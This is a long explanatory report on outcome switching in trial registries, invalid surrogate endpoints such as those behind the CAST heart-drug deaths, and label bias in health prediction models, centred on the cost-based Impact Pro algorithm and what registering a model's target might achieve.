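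The 55% includes many harmless edits. Changing "seizure rate" to "seizure rate as recorded by family members" counted as a minor change, although it makes the entry more useful. A smaller share, 23%, had a major change, meaning that a primary outcome was added, dropped, promoted or demoted. These figures involve some judgement. The raters agreed only moderately when they compared entries with papers, partly because 48 of the 292 papers never explicitly named a primary outcome. Of the 41 trials whose changes showed only in the version history, 13 had a major change.

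Companies changed their entries far more often than other sponsors (47% of trials against 14%). Holst and colleagues suggest that companies may keep better records, since a sponsor that never updates its entry will never appear to have changed it. *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, by Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues, found a similar but smaller gap. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the first and last registry versions of 27,227 trials of FDA-regulated drugs and found changed primary outcomes in 41%, with the share falling over time. The total is approximate because the model was good at spotting added and removed outcomes but less reliable on modified ones, which were the most common kind of change.

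### How common changes are, and which way they lean

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled 70 audits covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome and, from a smaller set of audits, that 50% to 75% have one in a secondary outcome. Results varied so much between audits that the primary-outcome rate in a new audit could plausibly fall anywhere from 10% to 68%. Discrepancies were no less common in more recent audits.

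The pooled figure includes both changes that authors explained and changes they hid, because most of the audits did not separate the two. Many also did not say which version of the registry entry they had used. Audits that used the latest version seemed to find fewer discrepancies than those that used the original. This could be because researchers edit entries to fit their papers, but it could also be chance.

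Frequent endpoint changes matter more if they tend to make treatments look better. Prieto and colleagues cite an analysis of trials in high-impact journals in which 54 of 82 major discrepancies (66%) favoured statistically significant results. In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) asked whether trials with changed outcomes also report larger effects. In their random sample of trials published between 2011 and 2015, 130 of 389 (33%) had changed a primary outcome. To compare effects, they converted the results of 338 trials to odds ratios, where a number below 1 favours the treatment.

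On average, the odds ratios in trials with a changed outcome were 0.84 times those in the other trials (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). If trials that kept their outcome had an average odds ratio of 0.80, those that changed it would average about 0.67, a larger benefit. But the gap nearly disappeared when the analysis excluded trials with more than two groups (the ratio was 0.96). Because the study compared different trials, the gap may also reflect other weaknesses in trials run by teams that change their outcomes. To measure the effect of switching itself, researchers would need each trial's result on its abandoned outcome, which authors often don't publish.

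### Registered cohort studies

Prediction models usually come from observational research, so audits of that research are closer to a developer's situation than audits of trials are. In a controlled cohort study, researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who didn't, but don't decide who gets it. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, published in *The BMJ*, covers 124 such studies that researchers registered on ClinicalTrials.gov within a month of starting, between 2014 and 2016.

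The researchers had switched a primary outcome in 60 of the studies (48%) and explained the change in two of them. In 57 studies they had promoted, demoted or introduced an outcome, so there was a published result to examine. In 44 of these (77%), the switch favoured statistical significance, because they had introduced or promoted a significant outcome or demoted a non-significant one.

Many of the original entries were too vague to hold researchers to. Only 30 of the 124 (24%) gave all four details that *SPIRIT 2025* now calls for. An earlier conference version of the study, *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions* (Song, Jespersen and colleagues), reported that researchers most often left out how they would combine patients' results.

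Registration is optional for such studies, so these researchers were probably more careful than average. Researchers who never register could well switch endpoints more often, but nobody can measure this without a registry entry. The comparison with health AI is still loose, because these studies estimated treatment effects. Their researchers were tempted by significant results, whereas a developer choosing between labels is more likely to be tempted by high accuracy.

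### What makes a registration bind

A registered outcome has to be precise enough for readers to tell whether the published paper changed it. Chen, Li and colleagues could not use 74 of the 559 published trials they looked up, because the registry entry gave no clear primary outcome. Another 92 trials had been registered only after they finished. If a health AI developer registered "health need over the next year", a model trained on costs, hospital admissions or the number of chronic illnesses could match the entry. An entry that named the exact database field, the period it covered and how to add it up would leave much less room to switch between these measures.

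Old versions also have to be easy to find. Holst and colleagues want registries to flag trials with major changes so that readers don't have to search the history. The equivalent for a model would be a public list of every label the developer had registered, with dates.

Someone has to check the registry to notice a changed endpoint, but only a third of the 676 trial peer reviewers surveyed in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) had done so. Many of the rest said it was difficult or inconvenient. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)* (Jones, Adams and colleagues, 2022) tested giving reviewers the registry information in a randomised trial, which ran at 13 high-impact medical journals, according to a conference abstract by Jones and colleagues. The published papers matched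 their registrations no more closely, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

Assigning the check to one person may work better. In *Discrepancy review* (2022), researchers served as extra peer reviewers for 21 manuscripts, solely to compare each one with its registration. Authors addressed most of their comments. A simplified version of the check took a median of 28 minutes for a clinical trial. This was a feasibility study, so it couldn't show whether the published papers improved, and only two of the 18 invited journals supplied manuscripts. Language models like the one Bulovic and colleagues used could make a first pass much less work, with a person confirming any discrepancies.

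Checking for changed outcomes achieves little without a penalty. COMPare found that 58 documented complaints led to one correction of a trial's outcomes. Journal editors have the most power before publication, when they can still reject the paper. But many developers of health AI sell their models without submitting a paper to a journal, so the penalty would have to come from a hospital refusing to buy a model whose label had changed without explanation, or a regulator refusing to approve it.

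## An agreed endpoint that misled: the antiarrhythmic drug trial

Comparing a paper with its registry entry shows whether researchers kept their endpoint, but not whether it was the right one. In the 1980s, drug companies and the FDA agreed to judge a class of heart drugs by whether they suppressed extra heartbeats. The drugs did, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) counted deaths instead, it found that two of them were killing patients.

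### Why extra heartbeats stood in for death

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and its electrical system. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, plausibly because an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that soon kills unless someone restarts the heart with an electric shock. Doctors therefore reasoned that a drug that suppressed the beats should save lives.

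Extra beats were also much easier to study than deaths. In 1982 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study that compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients. According to a copy of the CAST registry record hosted by Veeva, that was enough patients to test whether the drugs could suppress extra beats for a year, but too few to show any effect on deaths.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells philosopher Bennett Holman's history of how the endpoint won acceptance. The FDA and the companies held a conference to decide whether trials for approval had to count deaths. By Holman's account, the cardiologist who led the expert panel had company support, most speakers favoured the industry's position, and critics had little chance to challenge it. The FDA accepted suppression of extra beats as the endpoint, although several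 of its own staff said it did not guarantee that the drugs worked. Bernard Lown, a leading advocate of the theory that extra beats cause sudden death, had himself warned that only a minority of patients needed the drugs.

Leefmann assumes without checking that Holman's history is correct, so the claims about the conference rest on one scholar's work. But the endpoint would have been just as wrong if everyone there had been impartial, because nobody had yet tested whether suppressing extra beats prevented deaths.

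### How the trial worked

CAST began in 1987. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989 they had found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). Only these patients were randomly assigned to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

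This selection made CAST an unusually clean test of the surrogate. Everyone in the drug groups had already shown the response doctors wanted, so if suppression prevented deaths, fewer of them should have died.

The planners expected 425 sudden cardiac deaths over the whole trial but later lowered this to 300, because fewer patients on placebo were dying than they had predicted. According to *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, they set a statistical threshold for benefit, and the independent monitoring board recommended a matching one for harm. On April 11, 1989, the board reviewed the interim results and found, "to its surprise" according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs that month.

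The final totals, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, cover an average of 10 months per patient.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Researchers continued testing moricizine in a second trial, which also ended early. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a report on both trials, too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug, and the researchers saw little chance of a long-term benefit.

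Cardiologists still disagree about how widely the result applies. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 reappraisal, accepts it for patients like those in CAST but argues that doctors have wrongly applied it to patients with heart conditions the trial did not study.

### What makes a surrogate valid

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed four conditions for a valid surrogate. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* states them formally. The table lists them in plain words and shows how they apply to CAST.

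| Condition | Did extra beats meet it? |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the true outcome | Yes: the drugs raised deaths |
| The treatment changes the surrogate | Yes: the drugs suppressed extra beats |
| The surrogate predicts the true outcome | Yes: patients with more extra beats were more likely to die suddenly |
| The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome | No: deaths rose although extra beats fell |

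Write *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the true outcome. The condition that failed is P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*). Once the number of a patient's extra beats is known, learning which treatment the patient received should reveal nothing more about the risk of death. If that had been true in CAST, the risk under each treatment would have been

Σₛ P(death | *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s* | *Z*).

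The drugs reduced patients' extra beats, and fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, so this sum should have been smaller with the drugs than with placebo. Instead, the death rate was more than twice as high with the drugs. They must have affected survival in some other way, but the investigators could not work out how.

Researchers often accept a surrogate because it correlates with the outcome. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming, whose talk appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Correlation is enough for estimating a patient's outlook, but not for judging a treatment. One of Fleming's examples is an anaemia drug for people with kidney failure. Patients with higher red blood cell levels died less often, so researchers expected a larger dose to cut deaths by at least a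 quarter, but deaths rose by 30%.

A poor surrogate can also hide a benefit. Researchers testing gamma-interferon in children with a rare immune disorder nearly used the killing of bacteria as their endpoint, because they didn't want to give half the children placebo injections three times a week. They counted serious infections instead. The drug cut these by 70% and had no measurable effect on bacterial killing.

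Even a well-supported surrogate may fail with a new drug. Falls in LDL cholesterol predicted the benefits of statins, but torcetrapib increased deaths even though it improved cholesterol readings when added to a statin. Fleming therefore recommends pooling many trials to see whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the outcome. In 18 colon cancer trials, larger effects on recurrence did go with larger effects on survival. But recurrence comes so soon before death in that disease that using it as a surrogate saves little time.

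The condition that failed in CAST has a close equivalent for labels, with the patient's group in place of the treatment. People with the same label value should be equally ill on average, whichever group they belong to. To check this, a developer needs a measure of illness separate from the label, just as the CAST researchers needed to count deaths.

### Who decides whether an endpoint is the right one

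Regulators are mainly responsible for deciding whether an endpoint is suitable, with some help from ethics committees and from panels that agree on outcomes for a disease. Registration doesn't involve that check. ClinicalTrials.gov didn't exist in the 1980s, but an entry reading "ventricular extra beats per hour on a 24-hour recording" would have satisfied today's registration rules. The evidence against the endpoint came from a separate, publicly funded trial.

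*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that the FDA requires more evidence for ordinary approval than for accelerated approval. For ordinary approval, it accepts validated surrogates, such as LDL cholesterol for heart disease. For accelerated approval, which is meant for serious conditions with few treatments, a surrogate need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must confirm that benefit in a later trial. This route gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to the leukaemia drug imatinib. The FDA also used it to approve aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease in 2021, and three of its advisers resigned over the decision. In 2022, Congress let the FDA require that confirmatory trials be under way at approval and made it easier to withdraw drugs that fail them.

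Since 2018 the FDA has also published a table of surrogates that companies may use as primary endpoints. A team led by Joshua Wallach of Emory University looked for meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, on 37 of the listed markers for chronic diseases other than cancer. For more than half of the markers, the team found none that linked a treatment's effect on the marker to its effect on patients, Craven (2024) reported in *Study: Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses linking them to outcomes*. Some of these markers may still be sound, but being listed in the table is weaker assurance than it appears. For cancer, only one of 15 FDA validation studies found a strong correlation between a surrogate and survival, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*.

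The confirmatory trials that should catch bad surrogates often measure nothing better. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes a study of 50 accelerated approvals outside cancer between 2013 and 2024. The FDA converted 19 to regular approval, 10 of them on surrogate evidence, and seven products used the same endpoint both times. Repeating a measurement makes it more certain that the drug changes the surrogate, but doesn't show whether that change helps patients. Among 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, 63% gained regular approval, but 43% showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024).

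Cancer drug approvals have moved further from the outcomes patients care about. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes an analysis of 385 US approvals. Overall survival was the primary endpoint for 40% of them in 2006–2010 and 18.7% in 2021–2025. The share based on response rate, the proportion of patients whose tumours shrink, rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most of the recent approvals based on surrogate endpoints were regular rather than accelerated, so the companies had no automatic duty to run a confirmatory trial.

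Ethics committees review one trial at a time, but validating a surrogate usually takes evidence from many trials. Concern for participants can even lead researchers to choose a surrogate, as it nearly did in the gamma-interferon trial.

A core outcome set, an agreed minimum list of outcomes for every trial in a disease, gives patients a say in what trials measure. In *coreSCD*, Tambor, Robinson and colleagues (2021) developed one for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Their panel of 44 included 11 patients and advocates, alongside clinicians, insurers, officials and drug companies. They voted in three rounds, and an outcome made the final list if at least 70% of voters rated it critical. For long-term treatments, they cut 85 candidate outcomes to 10, including the frequency of acute pain, stroke, quality of life and death.

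In the final round, 73% of patients rated chronic pain critical, but it did not become a core outcome because too few of the other members agreed. Trial teams may also measure the core outcomes as secondary endpoints, so the list does not determine which result a trial's main conclusion is based on.

### When an endpoint depends on access to care

The sickle cell panel dropped length of hospital stay, intensive care admission and readmission because these depended heavily on each hospital's policies. It kept the number of hospital admissions and emergency visits, even though it acknowledged in its notes, *Proposed Changes to List of Candidate Outcomes for Final Delphi Round*, that going to an emergency department was "largely dependent on accessibility". The panel partly made up for this by also counting acute pain for which patients never see a doctor.

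Most sickle cell trials count only the pain crises that bring a patient to a health facility, according to Nandi, Ellis and Deshpande (2025), in *A Patient Centric Model for Vaso‐Occlusive Crises in Sickle Cell Disease*. But *A systematic literature review of frequency of vaso-occlusive crises* reports that 51% to 79% of patients manage crises at home because of barriers to care. The National Academies' *Sickle Cell Disease in Social Security Disability Evaluations* (2025) reports that many avoid emergency departments because of stigma, slow pain relief or fear that staff will think they are seeking drugs. In one study it cites, sickle cell patients waited 50% longer than people with a broken long bone, and being Black and having the disease each independently predicted a longer wait. The National Academies committee concluded that hospital and emergency visits are too restrictive a measure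 of the disease's severity.

Hospital practice can distort an endpoint after patients arrive. A recent trial of the amino acid arginine for sickle cell pain measured "time to crisis resolution" up to each patient's last intravenous opioid dose. Pharmacy Times' *STArT Trial Raises Questions About How Acute Sickle Cell Pain Trials Measure* (2026) reports that this time varied between hospitals by up to about 114 hours, and may mostly have reflected hospitals' practices for weaning patients off opioids and discharging them.

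It is harder to show that an access-dependent endpoint has led to a wrong conclusion about a drug. In an early trial that counted only crises treated at a medical facility, crizanlizumab cut crises from 2.98 to 1.63 a year. *Drug development for sickle cell disease* reports that a later trial, which also counted crises managed at home, found no significant difference from placebo. The wider definition may have contributed to the different result, but the early result could also have been due to chance.

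Randomisation gives trials some protection here. Suppose patients have five crises a year, a drug prevents two, and half of all crises reach a hospital. The trial will record 2.5 crises on placebo and 1.5 on the drug, which is still the true 40% reduction. But the trial will overstate the drug's benefit if the drug works less well for people who stay at home during a crisis, because patients with easier access to care account for more of the recorded crises.

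A prediction model trained on recorded crises would not have this protection, because its users compare patients with one another, and patients who stay at home would look healthier than they are.

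## Health cost as the label for illness in a care-management algorithm

People who get less care than they need also cost less, so a model trained to predict cost gives them lower scores. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured this effect in a commercial model that American health systems and insurers used to pick patients for extra help. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, although the model predicted both groups' costs well.

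### The programme and its scores

High-risk care management gives people with complicated illnesses extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. It is expensive, so health systems want to offer it to the patients who would benefit most. Estimating that benefit directly is hard because it requires comparing how each patient would do with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the neediest patients will benefit most, and use a model to predict need. By industry estimates, such models score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

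Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital to obtain one such model's scores, inputs and label, along with patients' medical records. Outside researchers rarely see all of these because most companies keep their models confidential. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients from 2013 to 2015.

The model used each patient's age, sex and a year of insurance claims, which listed diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. It did not use race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The developer treated predicted cost as a measure of need, and the hospital treated need as a measure of benefit.

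Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatic candidates for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

To look for bias, Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. Write *R* for the score and *Y* for an outcome in the following year. The scores are unbiased with respect to *Y* if

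E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White],

that is, if Black and White patients with the same score go on to have the same outcome on average. This is a test of calibration across groups, and its result depends on which outcome takes the place of *Y*.

| Outcome | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Total cost | In the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
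| Active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with similar scores had roughly equal costs, with Black patients costing 3% to 4% more, but their levels of illness differed. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Earlier studies suggest that the difference in blood sugar control alone would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

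### How lower spending became lower scores

Black patients' health costs were $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 lower than those of White patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialist visits, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

As a simplified example, suppose a White patient with four chronic conditions costs $12,000 a year, each further condition adds $1,800, and Black patients cost $1,800 less than equally ill White patients. A Black patient with four conditions then costs $10,200 and gets a lower score. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would give a Black patient with five conditions the same score as a White patient with four, because both cost $12,000. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily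 means being racially biased on health".

The shortfall in spending on Black patients appears only when they are compared with equally ill White patients. On average, Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2.

Lack of insurance can't explain the shortfall, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty contributes, because poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare. They suggest that Black patients may also get less care because of discrimination or less trust in the health system. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Researchers had known about the lower spending for at least two decades.

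A simulation estimated how many places in the programme the bias affected. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, it replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the disparity, and a replacement model would probably produce a lower share.

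### Three labels on the same data

The team also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each model, in the third of the data that the team kept out of training.

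| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. It also reduced the group's share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the three models' performance notably similar, but a hospital that loses money when its patients' costs rise might object to targeting about a quarter less spending.

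The second column weakens that objection. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, and it increases some other costs, such as primary care. The model trained on chronic conditions found nearly as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%). If a hospital had switched labels, the spending its model no longer identified would mostly have been spending the programme was unlikely to prevent. A developer who compared the models only on total cost, as was normal in the industry, would have missed this.

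Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examines a model that predicts doctors' diagnoses of diabetes. Its scores underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The hospital's Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than its White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so their diagnoses were probably less complete. If so, the new label reduced the bias without removing it, and the true difference in illness between Black and White patients was larger than one chronic condition.

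### What the manufacturer did

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis, and the company repeated it on national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. That cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

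The product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth defended it in a statement quoted in the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), saying the researchers had confirmed that the model "was highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The statement was true, but it did not address whether cost was the right thing to predict.

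UnitedHealth also argued that the score was only one of many things a hospital should consider, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the industry analyst Cynthia Burghard, who noted that the study covered a single medical centre and similarly asked whether the fault lay with the tool or with how the centre used it.

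The national replication largely answers Burghard, at least about the scores themselves. The hospital's own records show that its doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had kept the number enrolled from each score band but chosen the patients at random, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health in each band. Doctors at other hospitals may have done better, but a doctor can't easily enroll a patient whose score is too low to trigger a referral.

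### The registration an honest developer would have filed

The hypothetical entry below shows what the developer might have filed if the law had required it to register the model's target before training. The first line follows the wording of *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, a product page on which Optum promises to identify people "who will benefit most" from care-management programmes. The rest follows the model that Obermeyer and colleagues describe.

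| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Identify the patients who will benefit most from high-risk care management |
| Population | Insured primary care patients |
| Label | Total medical spending in dollars, added up from all insurance claims over the 12 months after scoring |
| Inputs | Claims from the previous 12 months, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs; age and sex; race excluded |
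| Measure of success | Share of the variation in next-year spending that the model explains (R²), among patients kept out of training |
| Reason for the label | Sicker patients usually cost more, claims record costs reliably, and the programme aims partly to reduce spending |

This is a good entry by the standards of trial registration. Every statement in it is accurate and, unlike most of the registered cohort studies, it gives all four details that *SPIRIT 2025* calls for.

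The developer also kept to its target, training the model on cost and defending it on cost in 2019, so an auditor looking for outcome switching would have found none. It also had little temptation to try several labels and register the most flattering one, because cost was the industry's default. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016), written for the Society of Actuaries, compared more than 40 models, all by how well they predicted or explained spending. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models.

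The model did well on the registered measure. The version of Impact Pro that used both diagnoses and prescriptions explained 20.7% of the variation in the following year's costs. Individual health costs are hard to predict, and this was the second-best result among the six models in the comparison that used the same kinds of data.

A rule requiring the developer to check for errors in different groups might not have helped either. Hileman and Steele compared predicted with actual costs by illness, age and sex, level of spending, generosity of insurance and region, but not by race. If they had, Impact Pro would probably have passed, because Black and White patients with the same score differed in cost by only 3% to 4%, which is within the 10% margin Hileman and Steele mention as a suggested standard for reasonable accuracy in a subgroup.

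The last line of the entry justifies the choice of label, which *E9* requires for an endpoint but a trial registry does not. The explanation would probably have satisfied most readers in 2016. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice for one of the reasons the entry gives, that the programme exists partly to save money. If asked for evidence that cost was a valid measure, a developer could have pointed to its strong overall correlation with illness, just as heart researchers once pointed to the correlation between extra heartbeats and sudden death.

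Registration could also have made the product easier to defend. UnitedHealth responded to the study by saying that the model did what its designers intended, and a public entry dated before training would have shown what they intended.

### Whether a reviewer would have noticed

The best argument for registration is that it would have publicly listed the program's goal, "patients who will benefit most", next to the model's target, "total medical spending". Anyone who knew that Black patients receive less care could then have asked whether equal spending meant equal illness, without needing the model's code or any patient data. The developer already had the data to answer, since it repeated the researchers' analysis on its own records once they approached it. On this view, the bias lasted because nothing prompted anyone outside the company to ask.

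Hileman and Steele's publicly available report came close to this disclosure. It described Impact Pro as a model that predicts future expenditures and, in the same short list, stated that hospitals and insurers could use the output to design care management. The vendors could comment on the results, an oversight group gave feedback, and an outside researcher reviewed the work, but the report did not examine race. Obermeyer and colleagues published their study three years later.

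But this was not a fair test of registration. The report was written for actuaries, who mostly use these models to set prices and compare insurers' risks, and for those purposes cost is what the model should predict. Nobody had asked its reviewers to judge whether cost was a good measure of illness. A reviewer with that job, and some knowledge of unequal access to care, would have been much more likely to notice the problem.

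Knowledge of unequal access to care has to come from outside the model. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues that a standard technical explanation of the algorithm would have shown the importance of cost but not the unequal access behind it. The words "race excluded" in the registry entry might have falsely reassured a reviewer who relied on the entry alone. To prove a suspected bias, the reviewer would also have needed a measure of health that did not depend on spending, broken down by race.

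The side-by-side entry would therefore have improved the odds of catching the problem, but only if someone had been responsible for reading it critically and able to demand evidence, because the entry would have passed a check for completeness alone.

On October 25, 2019, New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, the Star Tribune reported. In the letter, the regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare. They objected to the algorithm's effect on Black patients, even though the company had faithfully pursued its stated target.

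### Later tests

Other data suggest that the problem extended beyond one product or hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) used a public, nationally representative survey of Americans' health spending. Models trained on it to predict high expenses showed a similar bias, and simple statistical corrections reduced the difference in health between the Black and White patients in the top tenth of predictions.

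The consulting firm Milliman reached a different result in 2020, when it tested two of its own cost models for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and found no indication of racial bias. Milliman sells competing cost models, so it had an interest in this outcome. The test also used enrolment and claims files, which record an illness only if a doctor has diagnosed it and billed for it, so it could have missed untreated illness among Black patients. But the result may be right for those models, since the gap between cost and illness may differ between populations. A developer would have to measure that gap for each intended use.

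Two studies reanalyzed data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released with their paper. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found that when cost is the only label available, leaving out some inputs can make a model both fairer and better at finding sick patients, because extra inputs also help the model predict the part of cost that reflects access to care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for detecting a biased label from a small sample, and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the fairest of the three labels. A developer could feasibly run such a check before choosing a target, provided that the data already contained a better label to compare with cost.

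Some developers still look for bias in cost predictions by comparing predicted with observed costs in each racial group, a check that Impact Pro passed. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes a model for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, whose developers used this check. They also checked how accurately the model predicted emergency visits and hospital admissions in each group, but these, like cost, depend partly on where people can get care.

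### Cost labels in 2025 and 2026

Companies still sell cost predictions for choosing patients, though often alongside other targets. Optum's *Symmetry Risk Engine* (2022) describes the software behind Impact Pro, which includes models that predict future cost, hospital admission and avoidable emergency visits. Optum recommends using such models as "one component" to identify candidates for care management. An internal board now reviews models for unintended effects, including on health equity. Customers have to ask their Optum representative how the board evaluated a model, so the public cannot judge the review.

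A worked example in the same document shows how contact with doctors can raise a cost score. A 62-year-old woman with diabetes and several other conditions scores 5.16, which predicts costs about five times the average. Having diabetes adds only 0.05 to her score, while her 15 recent episodes of contact with doctors about it add 1.31. With the same illnesses but only five such episodes, she would score about 4.29. Frequent visits can mean worse diabetes, but they can also mean that a patient has a doctor nearby and time to go, and a model trained on cost cannot separate these causes.

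In a 2024 product sheet, *Analyze future risk and health care usage*, Optum promotes an engine for predicting costs and lists "identifying and prioritizing members who would benefit most" among its common uses. In July 2025, Solera Health, which directs people to health programmes, announced a tool that looks for patients at "rising risk", defined as people whose costs are likely to increase significantly within a year. Someone who becomes sicker without getting more treatment would not fit that definition. These documents show that tools with cost labels are still on the market, but not how many hospitals use a cost score to decide who gets help.

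Medicare also predicts costs, but to adjust its payments to private health plans so that plans with sicker, more expensive members are not underpaid. Even there, a study described in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) found that changing the payment formulas could reduce racial disparities without disrupting the system.

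California is moving its Medicaid plans away from risk tools that focus on cost. The state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) requires each plan to sort its members by risk, and most plans have used their own tools, many of them commercial. In its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025), DHCS criticises existing tools because they focus on cost and use of care and their methods are secret. It built ten models of its own, five for adults and five for children, and published what each one predicts.

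Four of the ten models predict underuse of care. They estimate who is likely to miss recommended treatment or check-ups over the next 12 months, for instance by not seeing a primary care doctor after an emergency visit. A cost model would tend to rank these people as low risk because they generate few bills. Among adults, predicted underuse was one of the main reasons the system classed someone as high risk.

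DHCS chose these targets after looking at the data. It tested each proposed outcome on historical records to see how common the outcome was and whether the results made sense, broke the figures down by race, sex and language, and consulted outside academics and health plans. DHCS limited the high-risk group to about 10% of members, and this group included 23% of the adults who later had one of the predicted outcomes. The models still rely on insurance claims, so a person whose illness no doctor has recorded may look healthier than they are.

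Plans must use the state's risk groups starting January 1, 2027, according to DHCS's *About RSST*. In July 2026, the department sent them instructions for submitting their implementation plans.

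## Publicly stated targets in liver and kidney allocation

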